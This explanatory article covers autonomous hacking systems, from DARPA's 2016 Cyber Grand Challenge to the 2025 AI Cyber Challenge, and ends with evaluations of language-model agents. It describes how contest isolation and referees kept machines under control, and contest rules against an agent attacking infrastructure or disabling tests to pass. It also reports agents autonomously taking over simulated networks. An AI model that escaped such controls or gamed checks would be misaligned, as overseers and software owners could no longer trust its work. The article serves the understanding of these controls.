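# What early autonomous hacking systems reveal about controlling AI cyber agents

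## Autonomous hacking systems and the 2016 contest

An autonomous hacking system finds security flaws in software, and then attacks or repairs that software, without a person directing each step. On 4 August 2016, seven such systems competed for a little over nine hours in a hotel ballroom in Las Vegas, in the final of the Cyber Grand Challenge. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US military, ran the contest and called the machines cyber reasoning systems. Each had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove that the flaws were real and patch them, with no human help. The organisers had to keep seven attacking machines under control, and their methods are of new interest because general-purpose AI systems can now do similar work.

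### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

Suppose a public library runs a small program on a server to store notes for its readers. A reader sends a note over the network and can ask for it back later, stating how many characters the program should return. The programmer forgot to make the program compare that number with the length of the note. If someone asks for more characters than the note contains, the program also sends whatever comes next in the computer's memory, which may be another reader's note or a password.

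The missing check is a vulnerability, a flaw in software that lets someone make it do what its owner did not allow. The glossary entry *vulnerability* from NIST, the US standards agency, also covers weaknesses in an organisation's procedures. An exploit is an input or program that takes advantage of a vulnerability, such as a request that draws out other people's data. A patch is a change to the software that removes the vulnerability or blocks its use. Here, one extra line that refuses any request for more characters than the note holds would be enough. A librarian in a hurry could instead stop the program from returning notes at all, which would end the attacks but also make the service unusable.

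Security experts practise on software like this in capture the flag, a contest in which players attack one another's services and defend their own. The organisers give every team a server with the same programs and hide a secret piece of data, the flag, where only a successful attack should reach it. Shoshitaishvili, Bianchi and colleagues (2018) explain in *Mechanical Phish*, their account of the machine that came third in 2016, that finding a flaw helps a team both defend and attack. Every other team's copy of the program has the same flaw, so the team repairs its own copy and uses the flaw to break into the others. It then gives the flag to the organisers as evidence that the attack worked.

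DARPA kept most of this for its machines. *World's First All-Machine Hacking Tournament*, the printed programme for spectators, lists three tasks for each player: protect its flags by patching, keep its software working, and search the opponents' software for vulnerabilities. To show that it had found a vulnerability, a machine submitted a proof of vulnerability, which had to produce an agreed effect that could be checked automatically. The referee, a computer system run by the organisers, executed and scored every submission. Because the score depended on working software as well as on security, a patch that fixed a vulnerability but broke the software would have done badly.

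### Why DARPA wanted machines for the work

In 2013 people wrote nearly all patches by hand, and slowly. When DARPA (2013) announced the contest that October, its programme manager, Mike Walker, said that patching a newly discovered flaw took days. Two months later, DARPA's *Announcement of Competition Under the America COMPETES Act* (2013) described the analysis of code as artisan work that often took skilled people weeks or months for a single problem. These figures measure different things, and neither includes the time before defenders know that a flaw exists, which can be much longer. Heartbleed, a flaw in widely used encryption software and a close relative of the library's missing check, was present in many of the world's computer systems for nearly two and a half years before a fix circulated in spring 2014. By then, according to DARPA (2016), it had exposed an estimated half a million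 secure servers. The agency also said that such flaws last ten months on average before someone finds and patches them, but it credited the number only to "analysts", so it is best treated as a rough estimate.

Delay hurts the defender more than the attacker. The library's programmer has to find and fix every serious flaw in the service while readers keep using it, but an attacker needs only one that the programmer missed. In the talk *A League of Extraordinary Machines*, Davidson, a computer scientist whose team came second in the contest, drew a timeline of the usual order of events. An adversary discovers a flaw, writes an exploit and attacks, and then someone produces a patch and installs it. He labelled the intervals in days and months. Walker spoke of the "structural advantages of network offense" and hoped that automation would someday give the defence a fair fight. His hope depended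 on machines speeding up repair at least as much as discovery, since a machine that can prove a flaw can also attack with it.

In its *Cyber Grand Challenge Rules* (2014), DARPA objected that the automatic defences of the time all relied on knowledge that people had already produced. An intrusion detector recognises an attack because an analyst has studied it and written its signature, and vulnerability scanners and patches depend on the same kind of prior work. Researchers also had tools that analysed programs automatically, but these assisted experts rather than replacing them. DARPA asked the teams to combine such tools into an unmanned system that could reason about a new flaw, prove it and devise the defence itself.

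The stated ambition was to combine the speed and scale of automation with "reasoning abilities exceeding those of human ...". Walker expected far less of the first machines. In the summary of his 2015 talk *Machine vs. Machine*, he predicted that they would be unable to compete seriously with expert analysts or to defend networks in real use. He compared them with the driverless vehicles in DARPA's 2004 desert race, which were not ready for the highway. The contest was meant to give the prototypes a separate league where they could improve against opponents of similar ability.

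### From 104 teams to seven

Registration began in 2014, and 104 teams signed up. After two practice events, 28 of them took part in the qualifier on 3 June 2015 (DARPA, 2015). Their machines had 24 hours to work on 131 programs, whereas human players in an ordinary capture-the-flag event get about ten programs and 48 hours. Between them the teams fixed all 590 flaws that the organisers knew of, though a flaw counted as fixed if any one team fixed it. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues had built their first system in two and a half weeks. It crashed only 42 of the 131 programs and prevented crashes in only 49, but it still qualified for the final.

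The qualifier was also easier than the final. A machine only had to make a program crash, which is far short of taking control of it, and no opponent was attacking at the same time. *House Rules* (Price, Zhivich and colleagues, 2018), written by members of the team that designed the scoring, describes the qualifier as an approximation of a single round of the final. DARPA promised each of the seven finalists $750,000 and gave them 13 months to prepare for the full contest.

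| Machine | Team | Who built it | Result in the final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mayhem | ForAllSecure | Company founded by researchers from Carnegie Mellon University | First: 270,042 points, $2 million |
| Xandra | TECHx | The company GrammaTech and the University of Virginia | Second: 262,036 points, $1 million |
| Mechanical Phish | Shellphish | Hackers from the University of California, Santa Barbara | Third: 254,452 points, $750,000 |
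| Rubeus | Deep Red | Engineers at the defence contractor Raytheon | No prize |
| Galactica | CodeJitsu | University of California, Berkeley, with Syracuse University and the company Cyberhaven | No prize |
| Jima | CSDS | Two researchers at the University of Idaho | No prize |
| Crspy | disekt | A capture-the-flag team based in Athens, Georgia | No prize |

The final ran for 96 rounds. Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge*, the archived record of the event, gives a start time just after 9 a.m. in Las Vegas and a duration of nine hours and thirteen minutes. DARPA's *CGC*, its summary of the programme, gives a less exact "nearly twelve hours". The organisers introduced new programs and retired old ones during the contest, so a machine could not simply perfect its defence of a fixed set. Less than six per cent separated the first and third prizewinners in the scores that Communications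 of the ACM published. DARPA confirmed the first two places the next morning but did not verify the third until 7 August.

Mayhem went straight on to compete against people in the capture-the-flag tournament at DEF CON, a hacker convention meeting in the same hotel, after the organisers invited it. It came last of 15 teams, and Walker had said beforehand that any other result would be shocking. Brumley, who led the winning Mayhem team, writes in *The Cyber Grand Challenge and the Future of Cyber-Autonomy* (2018) that Mayhem was ahead of some of the human teams for two of the three days. The final scores partly support his account. Mayhem scored 72,047 points, within two per cent of the team above it, but the tournament's winners scored 113,555.

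### What "fully autonomous" meant

DARPA's rules prohibited human assistance in any "cyber reasoning processes" during either event. The rules gave two examples of such processes, working out how a program functions and devising a patch. A team that broke the rule faced disqualification. At the qualifier, people could still watch their machine, start it, and restart it after a crash, provided that they neither gained nor used any knowledge of the programs under analysis.

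DARPA cut the teams off from their machines for the final. It told them in *Cyber Grand Challenge Event Information for Finalists* (2016) that it would end their remote access at 3 p.m. the day before and then remove the cable that carried it. After that, DARPA might run the machines through several competitions, only one of them real, and the machines would receive no special signal when the real one began. Teams did not have to attend. If a machine suffered a catastrophic hardware failure, the referees could try to reinstall its software from discs the team had handed in earlier, but the team could not help them. An air gap, meaning that a system has no network connection to the outside world, prevented help from elsewhere. According to DARPA's instructions for the referees, *Cyber Grand Challenge CFE Event Plan* (2016), the gap was meant to enforce autonomy.

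Reliability therefore mattered as much as skill. DARPA kept adding to its *Cyber Grand Challenge Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* (2013) until the eve of the final. In one question published there, a team described running a program that corrupted memory and shut down parts of the team's own system at random, to see whether the rest would keep working. During the final, the builders sat on couches within sight of the stage. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues compare the day to waiting outside an operating theatre.

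"Fully autonomous" described how the machines played once the game had begun. People had chosen the goal, written the rules and built in the methods, and the referees could pause the game at any point. The machines also worked only on a simple research operating system and small example services, as Walker acknowledged in the Department of Defense's *DARPA* report on the event, and the flaws they found, though impressive, were less complex than those in real software. Brumley adds that a machine looks only for the kinds of vulnerability that its programmers have told it to look for, whereas human attackers invent new kinds. Mayhem could write an exploit in a fraction of a second where expert humans were stuck, but it could not read a manual or log in to a website.

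### Language-model agents and the question they raise

A language-model agent is a general-purpose language model that pursues a task by using tools such as a command line or a browser. The model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce more text. Other software runs the commands the model writes and returns the results, and the model then writes its next command. This repeats until the task is finished or something stops it. A person can set the task in ordinary language without specifying the method. The same agent might read a program's documentation, test the program, search the web for similar faults and write a patch, without anyone having to build a separate component for each step.

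Such agents can now enter contests descended from DARPA's. CSAW's *Cyber Reasoning Challenge 2026* allows language models and agent systems alongside the older analysis tools and, much as DARPA did, bars human intervention once a scored run has begun. It also forbids entrants to attack the contest's infrastructure or any outside system, or to disable the tests to get a passing result. An agent with a command line and a wide range of skills has more ways to break such rules than a machine whose builders gave it a fixed set of actions.

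DARPA had several controls around its machines in 2016. It isolated them from the outside world, passed their submissions through a referee, shaped their behaviour with a score and kept people in charge of the event. It put no comparable limit on access afterwards, and released all the code that the machines had produced during the final. The final in Las Vegas went calmly, but that is weak evidence for any one of these choices, because a control may have worked only because the machines were narrow. To judge whether a control would hold for a language-model agent, one has to know whether it worked because of its design or because the machines could not do something that agents can now do.

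## How the 2016 machines found, proved and patched flaws

The seven finalists differed in detail but followed much the same sequence. A machine received a program, searched for inputs that made the program misbehave, turned one of those inputs into a proof of vulnerability, built a patched copy and decided what to send to the referee.

If DARPA had entered the library's note program in the final, the machine would have received it as a binary, the compiled form that a processor runs, without the source code that a programmer would read. It would also have had other programs to work on. In *the only winning move*, the pseudonymous analyst fuzyll (2016) used DARPA's raw data to count 15 programs in play during most rounds. A round could last as little as five minutes. To handle this work, each team had 64 servers with 1,280 processor cores in total.

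### Searching for a crash

Fuzzing means running a program on many varied inputs and watching for a crash. The fuzzer starts with a few valid inputs, such as an ordinary request for a note, and makes small changes to them. It might alter one character, delete a few or repeat a section. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), a popular fuzzer of the time, also records which parts of the program each input reaches. When a changed input reaches code that no earlier input did, AFL saves it and changes it further. This way, it can produce valid requests for an unfamiliar program without a description of their format.

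Fuzzing struggles when a program demands a specific input. If the note program asks for a four-byte code word before it opens the staff menu, a random guess has about one chance in 4.3 billion of being right, and a nearly correct guess may look no better than any other. Symbolic execution handles such checks by treating the input as a set of unknowns. The tool follows the program's instructions and records the condition the input must meet at each branch, such as the first byte being B. A constraint solver then finds values that satisfy these conditions, which gives an input that takes the program down the chosen branch. In Vamosi's *Inside DARPA's Cyber Grand Challenge*, a podcast made by the company behind Mayhem, one of the machine's builders compares fuzzing to guessing an answer quickly and symbolic execution to solving the equation.

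Solving constraints is slow, and each branch can double the number of paths through a program, so thirty independent yes-or-no branches give more than a billion. Researchers call this growth path explosion, and it makes symbolic execution impractical on its own for all but small programs.

The three prizewinners therefore combined the two methods. *Cyber Grand Shellphish* (Team Shellphish, 2017) gives the fullest description, explaining how the team's machine, Mechanical Phish, worked. AFL explored the program, and a symbolic engine named angr retraced only the inputs that AFL had kept. At each branch, angr checked whether a different input could take an unexplored path. If so, it computed that input and passed it back to AFL, which began modifying it.

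Defense One (2016) reported that Mayhem's own fuzzer, Murphy, exchanged promising test cases with the symbolic engine through a shared database. Fuzzing found 67 per cent of Mayhem's bugs and symbolic execution found 33 per cent, but Brumley warns against using these figures to rank the two methods. The symbolic engine often brought the search to a promising part of the code, and the fuzzer found the flaw from there.

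Xandra paired AFL with a symbolic engine called Grace. Its builders took particular care with the sample traffic that DARPA ran through every program, which the machines could record. According to GrammaTech's *The Cyber Grand Challenge*, a single program could produce thousands of recordings, most of them repetitive and too many for the slower tools to handle. A modified copy of AFL filtered them, passing on only those that reached new code. The filter also handled programs that issue a random number at the start of an exchange and expect to get it back. These programs would reject a replayed recording because it contains the old number, so the filter looked for such numbers and tried replacing them with the current one.

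### Turning a crash into a proof

To count as a proof in the final, a submission had to either crash the program with agreed values in two of the processor's registers, including the one that holds the address of the next instruction, or read out four consecutive bytes of the secret flag data. A crash alone was not enough. The register values were settled only when the referee ran the proof, and the machine had to control at least 20 bits of each. An accidental crash would match them about once in a trillion attempts.

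The note program could also have a second mistake, borrowed from an example in the 2018 paper by Shoshitaishvili and colleagues. It stores the reader's name in a space for 20 characters without checking the length. When a fuzzer eventually sends a longer name, the surplus overwrites neighbouring memory and the program crashes. Without needing to identify the programmer's mistake, Mechanical Phish would trace the crashing input symbolically to determine which parts of the crash that input controlled. It would then use a constraint solver to find an input that produced the agreed values.

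The library's original mistake is harder to notice because it can leak data without crashing anything, so a search for crashes would miss it. A separate component of Mechanical Phish tracked the flag data through the program and worked out whether anyone could recover it from the output. This analysis was also slow, and the component examined only inputs the fuzzer had already marked as interesting. The team concedes that it must have missed some leaks.

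Mayhem's engine grew out of academic work with a similar aim. *Unleashing MAYHEM on Binary Code* (Cha, Avgerinos and colleagues) describes a system that attaches a working exploit to every bug it reports, to show that the bug matters.

Shoshitaishvili and colleagues thought a general exploitation strategy too hard to design, so they listed the kinds of crash they expected Mechanical Phish to meet and wrote several techniques for each. The machine tried these one after another until something worked. The team later blamed this "bag of techniques" for part of what Mechanical Phish missed. Human attackers often use a program normally first, so that its memory is suitably arranged when they trigger the flaw. Mechanical Phish could not go back and do that, so it depended on the fuzzer happening to produce a crash in which the necessary conditions were already in place.

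### Rewriting the program

In the final, Mechanical Phish applied the same general protections to every program, whether or not it had found a flaw there, and never attempted a specific repair such as the library's one-line check. One protection inspected outgoing data for leaks, and another encrypted the records that tell a program where to resume after finishing a subtask. Because these protections slowed the programs, the machine then optimised the rest of the code to recover some of the lost speed.

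Brumley likens general protections to seat belts, which help whatever causes the accident. Mayhem added these protections, and when it found a particular bug, it also added a safety check to that part of the code. Xandra used both kinds of patch too. To save time, it left some of the program's jumps unguarded after analysing the code to prove they were safe. Davidson reports that an opponent got past Xandra's defences on only one program, in one round.

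The machines also differed in how thoroughly they tested their patches. Mayhem generated tests from the original program, ran them on each patched version and compared behaviour and speed. Mechanical Phish fed each patched program a handful of fixed inputs and checked only that it did not crash. Its builders had dropped fuller testing because fewer than two per cent of patches failed in their trials on the qualifier's programs. In the final, when nobody could restore that testing, the machine patched 78 of the 82 programs and had to withdraw 17 of the patches (22 per cent), ten because they broke the program and seven because they slowed it too much.

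### Choosing what to submit

Installing a patch took the program out of service for a round, so each machine needed a component to decide whether to use the patches it had ready. Mechanical Phish's simple policy was to attack as soon as it had a working proof and to patch every program once. Its builders, Team Shellphish, had assumed that about 70 per cent of the programs would be exploited, roughly the share that had crashed in the qualifier. The true figure was far lower, and the team ranks the policy among the worst it could have chosen.

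Mayhem patched only ten programs, by Team Shellphish's count. Its rules for patching were based on signs that an attack was under way or likely. If Mayhem had found a bug within seconds, for instance, its rivals would probably find it too. Alex Rebert, who led the team, told Vamosi that the machine also sent out crashes it could not exploit, so that a rival might waste time patching. Xandra's GameMaster component selected patches, network filters and proofs, and could withdraw a patch that performed badly. Xandra's builders gave 80 per cent of its computing resources to offence and ten per cent each to defence and management.

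The last two rows of this comparison use Team Shellphish's count of exploited programs and Davidson's rankings among the seven finalists.

| | Mayhem | Xandra | Mechanical Phish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Murphy fuzzer and Mayhem's symbolic engine | AFL and Grace | AFL and angr |
| Patches | General protections, plus checks at known bugs | General protections, plus checks at known bugs | General protections only |
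| Strategy | Patch few programs, on signs of attack | GameMaster selects and can withdraw | Attack at once, patch everything |
| Programs exploited | 11 | 4 | 15 |
| Rank in defence, attack, availability | 6th, 6th, 1st | 1st, 4th, 2nd | 2nd, 1st, 5th |

Xandra exploited few programs but did so early, which let it collect points from them round after round. *Xandra*, its builders' 2018 paper, reports that the machine used less power than any other and confirms that it ranked first in defence.

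### A duel between two toolkits

These strategy components chose only among actions that programmers had written beforehand, though from outside they could seem to be doing more. *DARPA CGC Recap* (Wiens, 2017), a post to a security mailing list, describes an exchange that Wiens and others found while analysing the final. One machine stole flag data from another's program. The victim responded in the minimum time possible with a patch that blocked this general kind of attack. The attacker then sent a reworked proof that got through the patch, and the victim stopped it with a network filter. The exchange took less time than very good human players would have needed to get the first attack working.

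The patch belonged to a standard set that the defending team applied to some of its programs, although the exchange reads like two players thinking about each other. Mechanical Phish's published list of attack techniques includes one for unprotected programs and another for programs with this protection, so a machine of that design could change its method by moving down the list. Mayhem's bluffing also followed a rule that its builders had thought of. The machines combined their prepared actions very fast and in ways that nobody had fully scripted, but no machine could add an action to its own set.

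Each machine had a short list of possible actions, known in advance, but it could still be hard to tell why it had chosen one of them. Wiens had talked to teams that could not explain afterwards why their systems had acted as they did. Some had kept too few records, and others had built systems whose design made it hard to tell which component had started what.

### What the machines found and missed

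*DARPA CGC Recap* (Auto, 2017) quotes in full a short tally of the final that the reverse engineer Chris Eagle posted to the same mailing list. The machines proved vulnerabilities in 20 of the 82 challenges, including at least five where the flaw was not the one the challenge's author had planted. Most of the proved flaws were stack overflows, the same kind of flaw as in the case of the reader's overlong name. Eagle thought only one proof had legitimately exploited corruption of the heap, the memory a program requests while running.

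In nine hours, the seven machines proved flaws in only 20 of the 82 programs, although every program contained at least one deliberate flaw, according to Lunge Technology's *Cyber Grand Challenge Corpus*. Bad luck or bad engineering explains some of the failures. Mechanical Phish found exploitable crashes in more than 40 programs but produced exploits for only 15, partly because someone had left a stray check in the code that excluded every challenge made up of several binaries. The difficulty of the programs also explains some of the failures. Nighswander (2017), a member of the Mayhem team, remarked in *CGC Wrapup Video* that these were not beginners' exercises.

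When DARPA (2016) announced the result, Walker called it "clear proof of principle" for cyber defence at machine speed. The best evidence for his claim comes from six "rematch" challenges, which the organisers modelled on famous flaws. One imitated the flaw behind SQL Slammer, a worm that disabled 75,000 systems in under ten minutes in 2003. Dark Reading reported that six of the seven machines patched this imitation and six proved the flaw. Six also patched the imitation of Heartbleed, but only one proved that flaw. According to Davidson, finding and patching the Slammer, Heartbleed and Sendmail imitations took under five minutes.

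Heartbleed received six patches but only one proof, and the difference matters because a machine that adds general protections to every program can block a flaw without having found it. This is a good outcome for the software's owner, but it is weaker evidence that the machine can reason about a flaw, which is what DARPA had asked for.

The Sendmail rematch raises the same doubt about discovery. Sendmail is an old email server whose address-reading code had a flaw known as crackaddr. The code lost count of brackets and so miscalculated how much space it had left. In 2011 the researcher Thomas Dullien cited the flaw as one that automatic analysis could not detect, and other researchers began using it to test their tools. According to *Challenge Information*, Lunge Technology's archived record of the challenge, the company Cromulence made the original code more complex and replaced the special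 characters with others, so that a machine could not reuse a stored attack. The modified program entered play in round 33. Four machines submitted proofs that failed. Mechanical Phish succeeded against four opponents in round 46, more than an hour after the start, and against five in round 47. The organisers then retired the program.

A commentator at the event had called crackaddr the Everest of program analysis, but Mechanical Phish may have solved it by fuzzing instead. The security blogger mechanicalnull points to a note in the later study of the contest which suggests that the fuzzer produced the winning input. To see how plausible this was, mechanicalnull ran a newer fuzzer on a laptop. It crashed a simplified version of the flaw in under three minutes, but when mechanicalnull doubled the size of the memory space, it found nothing in 24 hours. On the contest version, the fuzzer first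 needed a list of words that the program recognises. With that list, one run of about six hours failed, and a second run with the same settings found a crash in about an hour. Fuzzing can evidently find this flaw, but whether a given run succeeds is partly luck.

### Mayhem against people

Mayhem's match in the human tournament at DEF CON was a fairer test than it might appear, because the organisers had adopted the Cyber Grand Challenge platform that year, as one of Mayhem's builders tells Vamosi in *Can a Machine Think Like A Hacker?*. Mayhem came last even though it was playing on the system it had been built for and its human opponents had to adapt to it.

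A second machine, Mechanical Phish, took part less visibly, playing alongside the members of Shellphish, which had qualified for the tournament as a human team. The machine recorded what the players typed while they explored a program and used those inputs as starting points for its own search. On many occasions this let it reach code deep in the program that it could not have reached alone. Shoshitaishvili and colleagues report that more than half of the vulnerabilities the combined team found came from the machine working from human inputs. The team finished tenth with 78,044 points, about 6,000 more than Mayhem. It is unclear from the scores how much the machine contributed, since Shellphish's players were already strong. But the episode suggests that Mayhem, playing alone, lacked information about what a program was for and where a person would look first.

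### Breakdowns that nobody could repair

Some of the worst results had little to do with the difficulty of finding flaws. The machine that the security company Trail of Bits entered in the 2015 qualifier identified vulnerabilities in 65 of the 131 programs, the second-best total, and patched 94, but it finished ninth, two places short of the final. Trail of Bits' *How We Fared in the Cyber Grand Challenge* (2015) attributes the failure to how slowly the patched programs ran. DARPA kept its measuring tools secret to prevent cheating, so the company wrote its own. By their measure, the patches used too much memory but very little extra processor time, so the engineers saved memory at the expense of speed.

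By the company's own measurements, its worst patching method added 33 per cent to processor time and 69 per cent to memory use. DARPA measured increases of 76 per cent in processor time and 28 per cent in memory use. The machine's estimate of its own score was 106, enough for second place, but the real score was 21.36. The official measurement tools had been available at two practice events, but the patching component was not fully working until after the second. Restarting the machine, which the qualifier's rules allowed, would have made no difference, because it was running as its builders intended and they had measured the processor and memory use of its patches wrongly.

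Mechanical Phish met a related problem in the final. It was programmed to withdraw any patch whose performance fell below a set level. In round 39 it patched one program, and for the next two rounds the referee's measurements showed a steep drop in performance for all its other patched programs as well. Team Shellphish attributes this to interference between the measurements. The machine withdrew all its patches, and its score for the round fell from 2,792 points to 1,048, according to fuzyll's table. A person would probably have wondered why a dozen unrelated programs had slowed down at once, but the machine's rule for withdrawing patches did not include a check for faulty measurements.

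Mechanical Phish's builders worked hard to make it reliable. They ran five copies of its database on separate servers and designed most other components so that any of them could fail and restart elsewhere. In tests, the system kept finding and patching flaws with two-thirds of its servers down. These precautions guard against broken hardware but not against a mistake in the instructions, because every copy and every restarted component carries the same mistake.

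Mayhem's failure was the most conspicuous. Its builders were watching a feed of network traffic and noticed that it had sent nothing for a whole round. They knew at once that something was wrong, because it was programmed to send something every round, if only to confuse its rivals. Their only other evidence was the rack's power consumption and temperature, which showed that the machine was still computing heavily. They asked DARPA to let them reboot it. The organisers paused the game, audited the equipment and found no failure in the hardware or in their own system. Walker refused the request. "Sometimes that means autonomous systems fail," he said later of the rule on full autonomy.

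Accounts differ slightly on when Mayhem's trouble began. Nighswander dates the first deterioration to about round 30. Team Shellphish's figures show that Mayhem captured 185 of its 187 flags in the first 49 rounds, and fuzyll describes it as idle for the last 30 or so. A gradual slowdown fits these accounts better than a sudden crash. The builders' main theory is that data arrived faster than Mayhem could process it. By round 60 the machine was sending answers for round 58, and the referee rejected them as out of date. Near the end it seemed to start working again, perhaps because one program stayed in play long enough for a very late answer to count. A failing disk in the main database server may have started the trouble, but nobody knows because the team had seen no point in keeping detailed logs for a one-time event.

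The preparation made this kind of fault hard to catch. DARPA gave teams access to the real referee system in unannounced sessions that averaged 30 minutes, enough for five rounds, so a backlog that took dozens of rounds to build up would never have appeared. Team Shellphish observed signs of overload in several other machines during the final, which suggests that Mayhem's fault was unusual more for its severity than for its type. One of Mayhem's builders called it a really normal issue, the sort that a team running a live service would diagnose and correct.

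Mayhem won anyway, because it had a large lead and even an idle machine earned points for programs that still worked and weren't under attack. For a company using such a machine to defend its network, the same fault would mainly have meant hours without new patches while the machine appeared to be working. If the builders' theory is right, Mayhem spent the second half of the final preparing answers that the referee would not accept, and its programmers had given it no other way to respond.

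## What language-model agents can do that the 2016 machines could not

DARPA's second contest for cyber reasoning systems, the AI Cyber Challenge, ran from 2023 to August 2025. Entrants again had to build systems that could find and patch flaws without human help, but this time they could use language models, and the flaws were in real open-source software. By the end of 2026, general-purpose agents could take over simulated networks on their own.

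### A contest on real software

Forty-two teams entered. DARPA held a semifinal that August and awarded $2 million to each of the seven teams that reached the final (DARPA, 2024). Two of the seven had also competed in the earlier contest. Shellphish's Mechanical Phish came third in the 2016 final, which Trail of Bits had narrowly failed to reach.

*SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study by finalists and organisers, reports 48 scored tasks from 24 software projects. The projects included curl, a file-transfer tool, and Wireshark, a network traffic analyser with 4.9 million lines of code. The systems received source code, whereas the 2016 machines had only binaries. The organisers planted 63 flaws and wrote most of them by hand, imitating historical flaws, so that a language model could not recall the answers from its training data. Two-thirds of the tasks concerned a recent change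 to a project, and the rest concerned the whole project.

The final lasted about 143 hours, compared with nine in 2016, and each team could spend $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models. According to *PatchIsland* (2026), which describes the winners' patching component, teams could not interact with their systems after deploying them. The winning team's account, *ATLANTIS* (2025), adds that the systems' internet access during the rounds was limited to approved commercial language models and the resources needed to build the systems. This isolation was looser than the 2016 air gap because the systems relied on a connection to outside companies' models.

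The standard of proof was lower than in the 2016 final. A proof of vulnerability only had to make the program crash or otherwise misbehave, not take control of it or reveal secret data. The systems also did not attack each other.

### How the finalists used language models

In 2016 Mechanical Phish searched better when it could start from inputs that human players had typed. In the AI Cyber Challenge, six of the seven finalists used language models to supply the starting inputs. A model read the code that receives a program's input, worked out the expected format and wrote a short Python script to generate examples, which the fuzzer then varied as usual. In four of the systems, a model could also write an input to get past a check where the fuzzer was stuck.

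Suppose the library's note program accepts only compressed notes. A random change to a compressed file nearly always corrupts it, so the program rejects the file before the faulty code runs. A model that has the source code can write a script that creates the note and then compresses it.

Five finalists also used models to write proofs directly. Usually, models and conventional analysis tools first listed suspicious places in the code, and an agent with a debugger then tried to write an input that would trigger each suspected flaw. All five systems passed the agent's results, including failed attempts, to the fuzzer, because an input that almost works may need only a small change.

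Patching changed more than searching did. The 2016 machines relied heavily on general protections. All seven finalists of 2025 used language models to change the source code, so their systems could have added the one-line check that the library's program needed. The system then compiled the patched program and ran the proof against it. If the proof still worked, the model received the failure report and tried again.

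The teams disagreed about how much to leave to the models, as this comparison shows. Zhang and colleagues took the scores from the contest's database.

| System | Team | Use of language models | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | Team Atlanta | Several independent search methods, some with models, and eight different patching agents | 392.8 |
| Buttercup | Trail of Bits | Models only where conventional tools fall short | 219.4 |
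| RoboDuck | Theori | Agents lead the work from first suspicion to patch | 210.7 |
| FuzzingBrain | All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain | 23 separate model-based strategies beside ordinary fuzzing | 153.7 |
| Artiphishell | Shellphish | Models in many of its 53 components | 135.9 |
| BugBuster | 42-b3yond-6ug | Conventional search, with models for starting inputs and patches | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | Lacrosse | Fuzzing, with several models for analysis and patches | 9.6 |

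*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026) describes the 2016 machines as rigid pipelines. Buttercup came second with a design that kept some of that rigidity. Its builders divided the work into fixed steps and deliberately avoided the most powerful models.

### Results of the final

Together, the seven systems found 54 of the 63 planted flaws and patched 43, according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). DARPA first gave the total as 70 and later corrected it to 63. The share of flaws found rose from 37 per cent at the semifinal to 86 per cent at the final, and the share patched rose from 25 to 68 per cent. The 2016 machines proved flaws in 20 of 82 programs, but they worked under harder conditions.

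The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. DARPA counted 18 of these and 11 patches for them. Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 in ten projects, with 12 patched. The 2016 contest had no equivalent, because its programs were written only for that contest. Sheng, Woodcock and colleagues (2025) report in *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* that their small team's system, which placed fourth, found 28 flaws, six of them previously unknown, and patched 14.

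DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task and the average time to submit a patch at 45 minutes. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* defines the cost as that of any successful submission, which might be a proof, a patch, a verdict on another tool's warning or a report linking several of these, so $152 is not the average cost of repairing a flaw. The seven teams spent $359,000 altogether, including $82,000 on 1.9 million language-model queries. That is about $6,600 for each of the 54 planted and real flaws that DARPA counted as patched. A single system would probably cost less, since the teams often repeated one another's work.

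Reliability explains most of the gap between the scores. A Wireshark task needed about a terabyte of disk space, which probably brought down both Buttercup and RoboDuck. Lacrosse stopped working after its central scheduler ran out of memory. These failures resemble Mayhem's in 2016, and language models had done little to prevent them. Zhang and colleagues note that no team had tried using the models to make its system cope better with unusual software.

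Some patches also passed every automatic check but were wrong. The researchers gave the contest's flaws, with working proofs, to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent. It produced 53 patches that passed the automatic checks, but expert reviewers rejected 20 of them. Some stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did. One patch to an image library gave pictures the wrong colours at their edges. The two top-placed finalists, Atlantis and Buttercup, did better, but about 16 per cent of Atlantis's patches and 21 per cent of Buttercup's were wrong.

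### What general-purpose agents can do

The finalists' builders designed their systems for the contest's tasks. A general-purpose agent isn't designed for a particular set of tasks, so evaluators have to give it tasks to find out what it can do.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) compares models by how long a human expert would need to do the cyber tasks they can complete. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May 2026, estimates that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80 per cent of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. In February AISI had estimated that the length of task models could complete at that success rate had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, then did too well for the tests to measure them properly. Mythos Preview solved all six of the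 longest tasks, which take an expert between eight and twelve hours, on every attempt. It did so even though AISI had limited how much text it could process, which makes models look less capable than they are.

AISI also uses cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model has to attack in many steps. It describes its hardest range, Zero Energy, in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). AI companies publish their own results in system cards, which describe a model's abilities and safeguards. The most detailed recent one on hacking is OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which includes tests by the security company Irregular. Irregular describes those tests further in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*. *Open-weight models*, by the research group Epoch AI, collects findings on models that anyone can download.

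| Evaluator | Task | Conditions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, December 2026 | Take over Zero Energy, a simulated network with no planted way in | No human help, safeguards disabled | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run, the older GPT-5.6 Sol in none |
| AISI, May 2026 | Complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a simulated company network | Small, undefended network, with initial access provided | Claude Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10 |
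| OpenAI, September 2026 | Find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser | Source code, web access and up to 64 subagents, with no ideas from experts | GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 29 hours on a version lacking some protections, then in 12 more on the official release |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Do the same for the core of an operating system | As for the browser | GPT-6 Astra succeeded within 12 hours |
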